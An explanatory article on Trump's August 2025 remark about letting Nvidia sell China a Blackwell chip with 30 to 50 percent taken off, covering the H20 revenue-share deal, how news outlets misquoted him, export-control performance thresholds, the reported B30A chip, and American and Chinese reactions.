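# Trump's August 2025 remark about selling China a Nvidia Blackwell chip with "30 percent to 50 percent" taken off

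## What did Trump say, and how was he quoted?

On 11 August 2025, at a White House news conference, President Donald Trump raised the possibility of letting the American chip designer Nvidia sell China a weakened version of Blackwell, its best line of AI chips, saying he would "take 30 percent to 50 percent off of it". US export rules kept Blackwell out of China at the time. The remark was an aside in an answer about the H20, an older and weaker chip. The administration had just struck an unusual deal allowing Nvidia to sell the H20 in China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Reporters focused on the aside. Trump had said he would not allow Blackwell sales, except possibly of a weakened version, but some of the most widely circulated shortened quotes made this sound more like a plan to sell the chip.

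### The chips and the 15 percent deal

Nvidia's main products are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Training and running an AI system consists largely of such calculations. Blackwell, which includes the B100, B200 and B300, was Nvidia's newest generation of chips on sale in August 2025. When Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the design had too many transistors for conventional production, so the company connected two chips to work as one. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the price would be in roughly the same range as for the previous generation, Hopper, whose chips sold for an estimated $30,000 to $40,000 each.

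The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market to fit the limits on AI chips that Washington tightened in 2023. Selling a controlled product abroad requires an export licence, which is permission from the US Commerce Department to sell it to a given country or buyer. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales anyway. Three months later it "quietly reversed its policy", according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Huang announced the reversal himself on a visit to Beijing in mid-July. Nvidia's rival AMD confirmed on the same day that it could again export its own China chip, the MI308, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*.

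The best single account of what happened next is a Reuters story that the Malaysian newspaper The Sun printed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in July that the resumption of H20 sales was part of negotiations with China over rare earths, and had called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best chip". Nvidia still had no chips on the way, though. A US official told Reuters only around Friday 8 August that the Commerce Department had started issuing H20 licences. Two days later the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China as a condition of getting the licences.

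Much about the revenue-share deal was still unclear when Trump spoke. An official told Reuters they did not know when or how it would take effect, and the Financial Times reported that the administration had not decided what to do with the money. A Nvidia spokesperson would not confirm the 15 percent share, saying only that the company follows the rules the government sets. Nvidia's sales in China were $17 billion in its last fiscal year, 13 percent of its total, and AMD's were $6.2 billion in 2024, 24 percent of its total. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein estimated that the levy would cut gross margins on the China-bound chips by 5 to 15 percentage points, but overall margins by only about one point. Nvidia had warned that the halt could cost it $8 billion in one quarter. Those numbers make it easy to see why a company would take the deal, whatever lawyers and security experts thought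 of it.

### The exchange

Trump made the Blackwell remark at a news conference he had called to discuss crime in Washington and his deployment of the National Guard there. It began at 10:38 a.m. in the White House briefing room, according to the official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *The President's News Conference* (2025), document DCPD-202500841. CNN's rush transcript of the broadcast, *Trump Deploys National Guard to D.C* (2025), has a time stamp of 11:45 in the middle of the remark. Trump had already spent several minutes on his coming meeting with Vladimir Putin when a reporter asked for two questions, one about China and one about Russia.

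The reporter began by saying the administration had agreed to send China "the most advanced -- or advanced" Nvidia and AMD chips. Trump interrupted: "No, obsolete." The reporter repeated the word and moved on to the "15 percent of the profits" (a slip, since the deal concerned revenue). Trump, still on the first point, said the H20 was "an old chip" and that China already had it "in a different form, different name", or could combine two chips to match or exceed it.

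By contrast, Trump said, Huang also had "a new chip, the Blackwell", which was "super-duper advanced". Every later version of the remark depends on his next sentence. He said "I wouldn't make a deal with that", "although" it was "possible I'd make a deal" on a "somewhat enhanced, in a negative way, Blackwell", meaning a degraded one, and he immediately specified a reduction of 30 to 50 percent. He then returned to the full chip, calling it "the latest and the greatest in the world", and said that "they", presumably the Chinese, would not have it for five years.

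Within a few seconds, Trump had accepted selling China the H20, ruled out the full Blackwell, and left open the possibility of selling a reduced version.

Trump then described how he and Huang had arrived at 15 percent. He said he had told Huang, "I want 20 percent", for the country and not for himself. Huang had answered, "would you make it 15?", and they negotiated "a little deal". Ruwitch (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*, adds that by Trump's telling, Huang had asked for the export restrictions to be eased. Trump described a bargain with Huang alone, although the arrangement also covered AMD. He borrowed a term from property law, saying Nvidia was under a "restrictive covenant", which in real estate is a promise that limits what an owner may do with a piece of land. In his account, he was charging Nvidia for a release. "I released them only from the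 H20", he said, making clear that he had not approved a Blackwell chip.

About Blackwell he added, "I think he's coming to see me again about that", and said it would be "an unenhanced version of the big one". He can only have meant a weaker chip, since he had already said "enhanced, in a negative way", although an unenhanced Blackwell would literally be the ordinary one. He then compared the chip to fighter jets, saying that the United States sometimes sells them to a country "and we will give them 20 percent less than we have".

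Trump had spoken in similar terms before about selling fighter jets to allies. In remarks archived by The American Presidency Project, he announced a new American fighter and said that "certain allies" might get toned-down versions: "We like to tone them down about 10 percent". He explained that these buyers might not stay on America's side for ever. Both times he described downgrading a complicated machine as taking off a simple percentage, though in August he was talking about China rather than allies.

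Trump never said which Blackwell chip he meant or what the cut would apply to. Half of a B300 and half of a B100 are different products. A chip's performance can mean how many calculations it does per second, how much memory it holds, how fast it can read that memory, or how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips, and engineers can cut one of these and leave the others alone. Even on a single measure, a chip with 30 percent taken off would be 1.4 times as powerful as the same chip with 50 percent taken off. Reuters wrote that the figure was "an apparent reference" to the chip's capability, which is a reasonable interpretation, but Trump did not say this himself.

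CNN warns that its transcript "may not be in its final form", and it contains obvious slips, such as "if I'm going to prove this for you" where Trump must have said "approve". Two other transcriptions support it on the passages that matter. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast on Chinese technology policy, played the clip, and its transcript has the refusal and "although it's possible" in the same words. Durán, in *Trump opens door to Nvidia Blackwell China sales*, a briefing for the Australian business site Capital Brief, quotes the bargaining, the expected visit and the fighter jets with only trivial differences. Reuters also quotes the 30 to 50 percent figure.

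### Two kinds of percentage

Trump's answer mixed percentages of money with percentages of performance, and later events have added more percentages of money. On 1 December 2026 Huang described to the leaders of two House committees how he had bargained with Trump over the H200, a stronger Hopper chip that Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to approved Chinese buyers. Huang was under oath, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, reports that Trump opened at 50 percent of the proceeds, Huang proposed 15, and they ended at 25. That 50 percent is a share of revenue from a different chip and is unrelated to the 50 percent that Trump had talked of taking off a Blackwell, though readers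 could easily confuse the two.

| Figure | What it is a percentage of | Product | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, then 15 | Revenue from sales in China | H20 | Trump's demand, then Huang's counter-offer, which Trump accepted |
| 30 to 50 | The chip's power, on no stated measure | A possible weakened Blackwell | Trump, 11 August 2025 |
| 20 | The capability of a fighter jet | Jets for export | Trump's comparison, same answer |
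| 50, then 15, then 25 | Revenue from sales in China | H200 | Trump's demand, Huang's counter-offer, the settlement |

### How the refusal dropped out

The Reuters story in The Sun quotes Trump as saying, "Jensen also has the new chip, the Blackwell ...", followed by the figure of 30 to 50 percent. CNN's transcript has 26 more words between those two sentences, and Reuters did not mark the omission. The missing words include "super-duper advanced", "I wouldn't make a deal with that", and the clause in which Trump says a deal is possible.

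Reuters shortened Trump's answer in a way that changed the grammar of the quotation. Trump said Huang "has" the full Blackwell, which was true, since Nvidia was already selling it. His description of the weakened chip went with a different verb, "I'd make a deal". The Reuters version omits that verb, so the description seems to go with "has", and the weakened chip sounds like something Huang already has. News agencies routinely cut rambling answers, and the story's opening line does say that Trump "suggested he might allow" a scaled-down chip, so a reader of the whole article would have known that nothing was settled.

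Reuters also placed the quote "I think he's coming to see me again about that" directly after the 30 to 50 percent remark. In the transcript, some 200 words separate the two, most of them about the H20 and the 15 percent, and "that" refers to "the Blackwell". In the news story, "that" seems to refer to the chip with 30 to 50 percent removed, as if Huang were coming to get that product approved.

*Trump Might Approve 50% Scaled-Down NVIDIA Blackwell for China*, an article by the market research firm TrendForce's news service, cites Reuters for the remark but misreports what Trump said. According to the article, Trump said that Huang "has a reduced version" of Blackwell with 30 to 50 percent of its capabilities removed, and that he himself was weighing whether to approve its sale. That is a fair reading of the Reuters quotation, but Trump was describing a hypothetical chip, and the reduction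 was his condition rather than the specification of an existing product. The headline also gives only the top of the range.

The English version of *Trump Tightens Grip on Semiconductors*, a story in the South Korean paper The Asia Business Daily, has a different problem. It quotes Trump as saying, "We may allow transactions involving Blackwell processors with somewhat reduced performance". A second quotation begins "Specifically" and says that "their performance would be lowered" by 30 to 50 percent. He said neither sentence. They read like a summary that was translated into Korean and then back into English as direct speech, though the paper does not explain how it arrived at them. They are a decent paraphrase, and they keep the "may" that TrendForce's version weakened. But they attribute the word "performance" to Trump, and so appear to settle what he had left vague. "We may allow transactions"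 also sounds like a prepared statement of policy, whereas Trump was improvising and said no before adding that it was possible.

Other outlets reported the remark accurately, and just as quickly, without quoting the awkward sentence. In *Trump Suggests Downgraded Nvidia Blackwell Chip for Export*, last updated at 12:54 p.m. that day on the investor site Stocktwits, Gill (2025) reported that Trump would not approve the full chip and that exports "could be allowed only if" Nvidia reduced the chip's capabilities by 30 to 50 percent. This is nearly a model summary because it includes both the refusal and the exception and presents the number as a condition. Durán wrote that Trump "would consider" a scaled-back version. Months later, The Nightly's *Donald Trump says Nvidia's new Blackwell AI chip will not be shared* still reported his suggestion that he "might allow" one. The Nightly also repeated,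 almost word for word, Reuters's description of the chip as a scaled-down version of Nvidia's "next-generation" GPU, which was imprecise even in August because Blackwell was then the current generation.

### Whose number was it?

In the transcript, Trump uses the 30 to 50 percent figure to explain what kind of Blackwell he himself might make a deal on. He does not say that Huang wanted to sell China a chip cut by that much. He says only that he thinks Huang will come back to talk about Blackwell. The words that follow, "but that will be an unenhanced version", read most naturally as Trump's limit on what such a visit could achieve.

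The rest of Trump's answer supports this reading. He told the reporters that Huang had asked for 15 percent, but he did not attribute the 30 to 50 percent figure to Huang.

It is not certain where the range came from. Trump's phrase "coming to see me again" suggests that he and Huang had already discussed Blackwell, and either of them could have raised the numbers then. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by TrendForce, Nvidia said in April that it would develop another chip for China and seek approval for it, and that it could not scale the Hopper design down any further. That left Blackwell as the obvious basis for the new chip. By 22 August Huang was saying publicly, "I'm offering a new product to China", which he called "the follow-on to H20", and he added that the decision belonged to the US government (Fortune, 2025). The statements from Nvidia and Huang show that he wanted to sell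 China a successor to the H20, but Trump's remark of 11 August is poor evidence for it.

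## How powerful would the chip have been, and why did export-control hawks object?

Trump did not say which Blackwell chip he meant or how the reduction would be measured, so any estimate of the weakened chip's power has to assume both. By the measure in the US export rules, which is the natural one to use, a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 percent taken off would have been at roughly three to nine times the main limit for sales to China.

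### How the export rules rate a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, set the limit in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that Nvidia designed the H20 to satisfy. The bureau rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers being processed. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. A chip scores 4,800 if it does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, and the bureau starts from a presumption that it will refuse one.

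Many of the speeds on Nvidia's datasheets assume "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Sparsity usually doubles the advertised speed, but it does not count towards TPP.

The H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, the standard Hopper chip, lists 3,958 trillion with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without it, for a TPP of about 15,800. The H20's TPP is therefore 85 percent lower than the H100's.

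Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips cannot. The server vendor Exxact lists 112 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second for a board of eight B100s. Halving that to remove the gain from sparsity, dividing by eight chips and multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of 28,000. For the B300, Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps Blackwell B30A For China* reports 15 quadrillion operations a second, or a TPP of 60,000, and most published estimates start from that figure. Nvidia's current specifications for its eight-chip boards give a slightly lower TPP of 54,000 for each B300, and 36,000 for each B200.

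| Chip | Full TPP | 30 percent off | 50 percent off | Cut needed to get down to 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B100 | 28,000 | 19,600 | 14,000 | 83 percent |
| B200 | 36,000 | 25,200 | 18,000 | 87 percent |
| B300, at Nvidia's listed speed | 54,000 | 37,800 | 27,000 | 91 percent |
| B300, at the speed first reported | 60,000 | 42,000 | 30,000 | 92 percent |

Even half a B100, the weakest product in the table, would have had about six times the TPP of the H20. Its TPP would have been slightly below that of the H100, which Washington also did not allow into China.

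A TPP below 4,800 would not have been enough to avoid the strict control. The bureau also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, to stop companies from selling several small, fast chips in place of one big one. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the same strict control if its density is 5.92 or more. A milder control begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a much lower density. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under that threshold, almost certainly by design.

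Even with 30 to 50 percent taken off, a Blackwell would have exceeded the export-control limits. The Commerce Department can license chips above those limits, so Trump was free to approve one.

### Which part to weaken

TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic speed, which is one of the things Nvidia could have cut. Arithmetic speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference (running a finished model), because the chip has to reread the model for each new piece of text.

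Nvidia used this difference when it designed the H20. It cut arithmetic speed by 85 percent from the H100's but kept 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and fast links between chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported that the H20 was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models, one of the H100's two main jobs.

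The Trump administration's April 2025 restrictions covered memory bandwidth, with a threshold of 1.4 terabytes a second. Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the RTX6000D, whose bandwidth is 1.398 terabytes a second, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia working on new AI chip for China that outperforms the H20* (2025). Because Nvidia can design so closely to a limit, an instruction as loose as "30 percent to 50 percent" could have given it a lot of room in designing the chip.

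The hawks' numbers look somewhat inflated because the B300 gets its very high TPP from 4-bit arithmetic. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), most AI training probably did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic at the end of 2025. Nvidia's specifications give the B300 a score of 36,000 on 8-bit numbers, so a chip with half its performance would score 18,000. That is still almost four times the limit, but only about 14 percent better than an H100, while the official TPP makes the halved chip look nearly twice as good.

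### The B30A

Eight days after Trump spoke, Reuters reported, in a story that BNN Bloomberg carried, that Nvidia was developing a chip that fitted his description. Two unnamed people said the chip, tentatively called the B30A, would have one piece of silicon where the B300 has two. It would probably deliver half the B300's computing power, and it would keep high-bandwidth memory and NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Nvidia had not settled the specifications but hoped to give Chinese customers samples as early as September.

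Half of a B300 matches the largest reduction Trump mentioned, 50 percent. Lutnick said of Huang on CNBC that day, "I've listened to him pitch the president", so Trump may well have been describing a product he had already heard about. Lutnick did not say when the pitch took place or whether it included a percentage.

The most detailed analysis of the B30A is *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes the sale. The institute put the chip's TPP at about 30,000, more than 12 times the H20's, and its memory bandwidth at 4 terabytes a second. It said the chip would exceed the export threshold by more than 18 times, using the 1,600 line for dense chips. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, whom the news site Domino Theory cited in late August, said more than 12 times, which fits the 2,400 line. The chip's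 TPP is only about six times the main limit of 4,800.

The reported prices were about $22,500 for a B30A and $53,000 for a B300, so two B30As would have cost less than one B300. Saif Khan, who worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, told Domino Theory that China could probably match a B300 data centre by buying twice as many of the weaker B30As.

The Institute for Progress estimated what a Chinese buyer would pay to match a B300 cluster using B30As. Servers would cost 1.1 times as much, networking twice as much and energy 0.8 times as much. Weighting these by their usual shares of the total (71, 19 and 10 percent) gives 1.24, so the Chinese cluster would cost about a quarter more. The institute had no B30A servers to price and borrowed several inputs from the H20, so the exact figure is not very reliable. Still, for a buyer with enough money, the main effect of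 halving the chip seems to be a higher cost.

Trump's comparison with fighter jets fails because data centres routinely combine chips, while an air force cannot join two weakened jets into one good one. Taking 20 percent off each jet therefore limits the buyer, but the number of chips sold, which Trump did not mention, matters at least as much as the quality of each. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing about the later proposal to sell the H200, thought the real issue was whether China got a few hundred thousand chips or several million.

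### What sales might have done to the American lead

In October 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated how much computing power each country would gain in 2026 under nine scenarios. The ranges in the table mostly reflect whether chipmakers could expand production to meet Chinese demand or would have to take chips from other customers.

| Scenario for 2026 | American gain as a multiple of China's |
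|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 |
| No exports, some smuggling | 11.2 to 11.7 |
| China buys 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| China buys 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| All US chip companies sell to China on a large scale | 0.9 to 1.6 |

The institute expected US companies to make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, with three quarters of them staying in the United States, and Chinese companies to make the equivalent of 167,000. The US share staying at home would be about 31 times the Chinese total. That ratio covers only computing power added in 2026. For all AI computing power already installed, Domino Theory cited an estimate of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, a ratio of five to one.

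The institute's headline comparison, in which the American advantage falls from 31 to 4, exaggerates the effect of legal sales because the figure of 31 excludes smuggled chips. The institute estimates that smugglers bring China about 4 percent of American output, which cuts the advantage to less than 12 before Nvidia sells any B30As. A fall from 12 to 4 is still very large.

The Reuters story *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead* describes the fourfold case as a "median scenario" with a small amount of exports, but in the institute's report it is the conservative export scenario and involves chips equivalent to more than a million B300s. Tim Fist, the institute's director of emerging technology policy, told Reuters that allowing exports in any meaningful quantity would be "functionally ending the export control regime". All the export scenarios assume that Beijing would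 let Chinese companies buy the chips.

### Did China already have an equal?

Trump defended the H20 deal by saying that China already had the same thing under a different name, probably meaning Huawei's Ascend 910C. The Institute for Progress's comparisons with Nvidia chips imply that the 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,000 to 14,000, at least five times the H20's, so Trump was right about raw computing power and even understated his case. But he was wrong about inference, where the H20 is strongest. The 910C has less memory bandwidth, at 3.2 terabytes a second against the H20's 4. In The Guardian's *Trump Raises Concerns by Suggesting Nvidia's Advanced AI Chips May Be Sold* (2025), Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University said that calling the H20 second-tier was "an outdated conception of the state of the market", since inference makes up a growing share of AI work.

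Trump's claim was weaker on supply. US officials put Huawei's 2025 capacity at no more than 200,000 Ascend chips, while other estimates reached 700,000 or more, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* (July 2025). The higher estimates include silicon that Huawei obtained through front companies from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that also makes Nvidia's chips. By the time of Rhodium's analysis, Nvidia had shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwells that year. According to the Institute for Progress, every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart contained TSMC processors and South Korean memory, so some of what China "already had" was made abroad.

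Huawei can also make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, and it sells a system called CloudMatrix that connects 384 of its 910Cs. But the number of chips Huawei can make limits this approach, and the system needs 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's best Blackwell servers to do the same work.

Trump's other claim, that "they" would not have Blackwell for five years, is harder to check because the five years run until August 2030. According to the Institute for Progress, Huawei's published plans had no chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. The H200 came out in 2024, so the planned delay is about three years. With the same delay, Huawei would match the B300 around 2028, sooner than Trump said. The factory shortages could easily make it later, especially in large numbers. Five years is possible but somewhat long, and the claim does not account for smuggled Blackwells.

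### What the hawks said in August

In the week after the news conference, members of Congress mostly attacked the H20 deal and the 15 percent payment. The weakened Blackwell was still hypothetical, and Reuters had not yet reported on the B30A.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, was the first to react. He told the Financial Times he was concerned about the government "taking a cut" of the sales. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025), published on 14 August, quotes his warning against a precedent that "incentivizes the government to grant licenses" for technology that would improve China's AI. It also quotes Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, who said that "putting a price on our security concerns" would show China and America's allies that US principles were negotiable.

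On 15 August the Democratic senators Mark Warner and Chuck Schumer signed a letter telling Trump that the Nvidia deal "blatantly violates the purpose of export control laws". Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick on 18 August that "[w]e can't let the CCP use American chips to train AI models" for China's military and censors. Domino Theory quotes both letters.

Later in the month, once they had the B30A's reported specifications, specialists argued directly against exporting a weakened Blackwell. Konstantin Pilz of RAND told Domino Theory that it would be "a drastic and unprecedented weakening of export controls". Pilz also argued that civilian and military uses are hard to separate, because the chips are general-purpose and Chinese companies cooperate with the military. Iain Boyd of the University of Colorado pointed to the design of missiles and drones, where faster computers give more accurate results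 in less time.

### Objections to the payment

The 15 percent drew separate objections that would apply even to a harmless chip. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Reuters that the arrangement gave officials "an incentive to control things, to then extract a payment". Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Gordon it suggested that "political whim", rather than any calculation about Chinese military power, was deciding what companies could export.

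The 15 percent charge faced two legal problems. The US Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and some analysts called the charge an export tax. Reuters noted that the ban covers taxes and duties but allows user fees. However, a user fee normally pays for a service, and a charge that rises with a company's revenue looks more like a tax. Calling it a fee would also create a problem under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which underlies the licensing system and bars the government from charging fees for licence applications. An official told Reuters that the administration would comply with the law but did not explain how.

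Dropping the payment would have resolved all of these objections but not the military one, because a free licence for the B30A would have put the same chips in China.

### The case for selling

Lutnick had given the administration's main argument in July. He wanted to sell China enough that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning Nvidia's chips and the software that runs on them. Nvidia similarly argued that if Chinese developers could not buy its chips, they would switch completely to rivals such as Huawei. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent extended the argument to other countries on 13 August, saying he did not want Huawei to have "a digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

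Rhodium Group describes this approach as a "sliding scale", in which Washington permits better exports as Chinese chips improve, so that American companies can always compete. The Biden administration preferred to "freeze in place" what China could buy and let the gap widen. Trump's percentage instead ties the export limit to the best American chip, so the limit would rise with every new Nvidia generation, regardless of Huawei's progress. Nvidia's preliminary specifications for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, imply a TPP of about 140,000. Half of that would exceed the TPP of a full B300.

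Rhodium's analysts accepted that Nvidia's software gave it a real hold on Chinese developers for now, but doubted that the hold would last. Huawei was working on software to run programs written for Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies had learned from three years of changing American rules to keep an alternative ready. A sliding scale would give Beijing another reason to support its own chipmakers, since each improvement at Huawei would push Washington to allow better American chips.

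The main factual dispute is whether Huawei is held back by a lack of customers or by a lack of factories and memory. Nvidia's sales in China slow Huawei down if it lacks customers. But if production is the limit, Huawei will sell everything it can make anyway, and Nvidia's chips add to China's total. The evidence from 2025 points to production, which favours the hawks. The Institute for Progress cites estimates that only 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's AI chips came out usable, against a likely 60 to 80 percent for Blackwell, and it expected Chinese memory production in 2026 to be enough for only 275,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. With those problems, Huawei also could not supply the rest of the world, which makes Bessent's fear look premature. The argument for selling gets stronger if Huawei solves its production problems, because it would then be competing for customers.

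The two sides wanted different things, so better production data would not settle the whole disagreement. Lutnick and Bessent were weighing market share, influence over technical standards and a trade negotiation in which China controlled the rare earths. The hawks mainly wanted to keep the largest possible lead in computing power, which Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security called "the most defensible advantage that the U.S. has". A sale could meet Lutnick's standard by making Chinese companies more dependent on Nvidia and still fail Egan's by giving them more computing power. Egan also doubted that such sales leave the seller much control: "Once you export a physical chip, it's gone forever." China could keep using the chips it had even if Washington refused to sell more.

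## How did Chinese media and officials respond?

China's only known official response to the Blackwell remark was three noncommittal sentences from a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian. Chinese news outlets reported the remark fairly accurately. State media were attacking Nvidia at the time, but that campaign was about the H20 chip and had begun before Trump spoke. Foreign readers heard about all of this within a few days, so they could easily mistake the campaign for a response to Trump.

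### News reports of the remark

Trump's news conference began at 10:38 p.m. Beijing time. Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) appeared at 12:31 a.m. Beijing time on 12 August, so Chinese reports of the remark date from that day or later.

Caixin, a Chinese business publisher, covered the remark that evening in a briefing from its English-language service, *Trump Teases China Sales for Advanced Nvidia Chips* (2025). The briefing reported that Trump was open to Blackwell sales if Nvidia cut the chip's performance by 30 to 50 percent, but left out his refusal to sell the full chip. It presented the H20 deal as part of his persistent effort to get money for the United States in return for trade concessions.

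The technology news site TMTPost reported in the summary of its article *Trump Says He Originally Asked Nvidia to Pay 20%* that Trump would not allow Blackwell sales to China but might allow a scaled-down version. Further down, however, the article reprints Reuters' shortened quotation, which omits the refusal. TMTPost also gave the cut as "30% or 50%" instead of a range.

The fullest summary in Chinese appeared in *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2025), a weekly bulletin on trade measures from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a trade agency of the Shenzhen city government. On 18 August it reported that Trump would not let Nvidia sell Blackwell to China unless the company cut the chip's performance sharply, "for example" by 30 to 50 percent. It also reported his claim that China would not have the chip for five years.

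The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid in the People's Daily group, focused more on the money. Its 12 August report, *几无先例!美政府从对华出口芯片“抽成”引哗然,多种政策疑成“创收手段* (倪, 2025), described the 15 percent payment as almost unprecedented. Song Guoyou, a United States specialist at Fudan University, told the paper that such interference would make foreign companies less certain about doing business in America. The next day, *白宫:英伟达AMD上缴15%在华收入,或扩大至更多公司* (孔, 2025) reported that Trump had confirmed the payment and that the White House might extend it to other companies. Neither article mentioned Blackwell, although the second drew on Trump's remarks of 11 August. No state-media commentary on the Blackwell remark itself has surfaced, though some may exist.

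Chinese words for a product with features removed include 缩水版 ("shrunken version") and the ruder 阉割版 ("castrated version"). The Shenzhen bulletin wrote that performance would be "reduced". *黄仁勋：对华出口新款芯片谈判尚须时间*, from the Chinese service of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, called the proposed Blackwell a 减配版 ("reduced-specification version"). *美方政策出现转向,中方强调互利共赢,美国批准高性能芯片对华出口*, by 倪 and 丁 in the Global Times, later used the same word for the H20. The ruder image appeared in English in the state newspaper China Daily, whose *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025) called the H20 "'customized', if not castrated" for the Chinese market.

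### The foreign ministry's answers

On 12 August a Reuters reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about Trump's suggestion that he might allow a special version of Blackwell, which would probably be more powerful than the H20. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Remarks on August 12, 2025* (2025), Lin referred the reporter to the "competent authorities" for specifics. He added that China had already made its position on American chip exports clear, and that he hoped Washington would "take concrete actions" to keep supply chains "stable and unimpeded".

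Lin neither welcomed the weakened chip nor rejected it. His hope for unimpeded supply chains is at most weak evidence that Beijing wanted fewer controls. He gave the same referral that day when asked about the tariff truce and Trump's wish to sell more soybeans.

News reports more often quoted an answer Lin had given a day earlier, when Reuters and the BBC asked him about the 15 percent payment. He replied only that China had "made its position clear more than once" on American chip exports. He could not have been responding to the Blackwell remark, because the ministry had posted *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Remarks on August 11, 2025* (2025) by 8:25 p.m. Beijing time, more than two hours before Trump's news conference began.

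The Global Times article of 12 August made that reply look harsher than it was by following Lin's words with the ministry's usual objection to the "politicization and weaponization" of trade and to the "malicious blockade" of China. Lin did use this language on 11 August, but in answer to a different question about American controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

### The campaign against the H20

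When the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to resume in July, some American officials explained the decision in ways that annoyed Beijing. Lutnick made both his "fourth best" and "addicted" comments in a CNBC interview on 15 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*. "Addicted" was an especially poor word choice for a Chinese audience, presumably because of the nineteenth-century Opium Wars.

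Washington was also considering ways to track exported chips. In May two members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to include mechanisms for detecting smuggling. In July the administration's AI Action Plan proposed exploring features that verify a chip's location. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain back doors, or hidden ways to get past a device's security, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The ministry suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

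Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the H20's alleged security risks and submit evidence. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator cited the lawmakers' proposal and claimed that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. Nvidia immediately denied the charge in a statement quoted in Tang's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025), saying its chips had no back doors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them".

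Nvidia had good reason to take the summons seriously, although a summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. In March 2023 the same regulator opened a formal security review of Micron, an American memory-chip maker, and less than two months later it ruled that Micron had failed. Some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop Micron's products. The regulator had not opened such a review of Nvidia.

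A commentary published on 1 August asked, "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" It raised the prospect of electric cars losing power on the motorway and demanded proof that the chips were safe. News organisations around the world attributed it to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, but the newspaper never printed it, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. Meng Fanzhe, one of the paper's commentary editors, wrote it for the paper's commentary account on WeChat, China's main messaging app, where it ran with a chatty video. He signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy", whereas commentaries that give the leadership's agreed view carry the formal byline "People's Daily commentator". The post was official enough to worry Nvidia's customers, but it is weak evidence of what China's top leaders thought.

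The China Daily editorial on 4 August focused more on American motives than on back doors. It argued that Washington had allowed H20 sales because Chinese companies were getting better at making AI chips. An earlier remark by David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, gave that argument good support. He had said the policy would "deprive Huawei" of a huge Chinese market that the company could use to grow and compete abroad.

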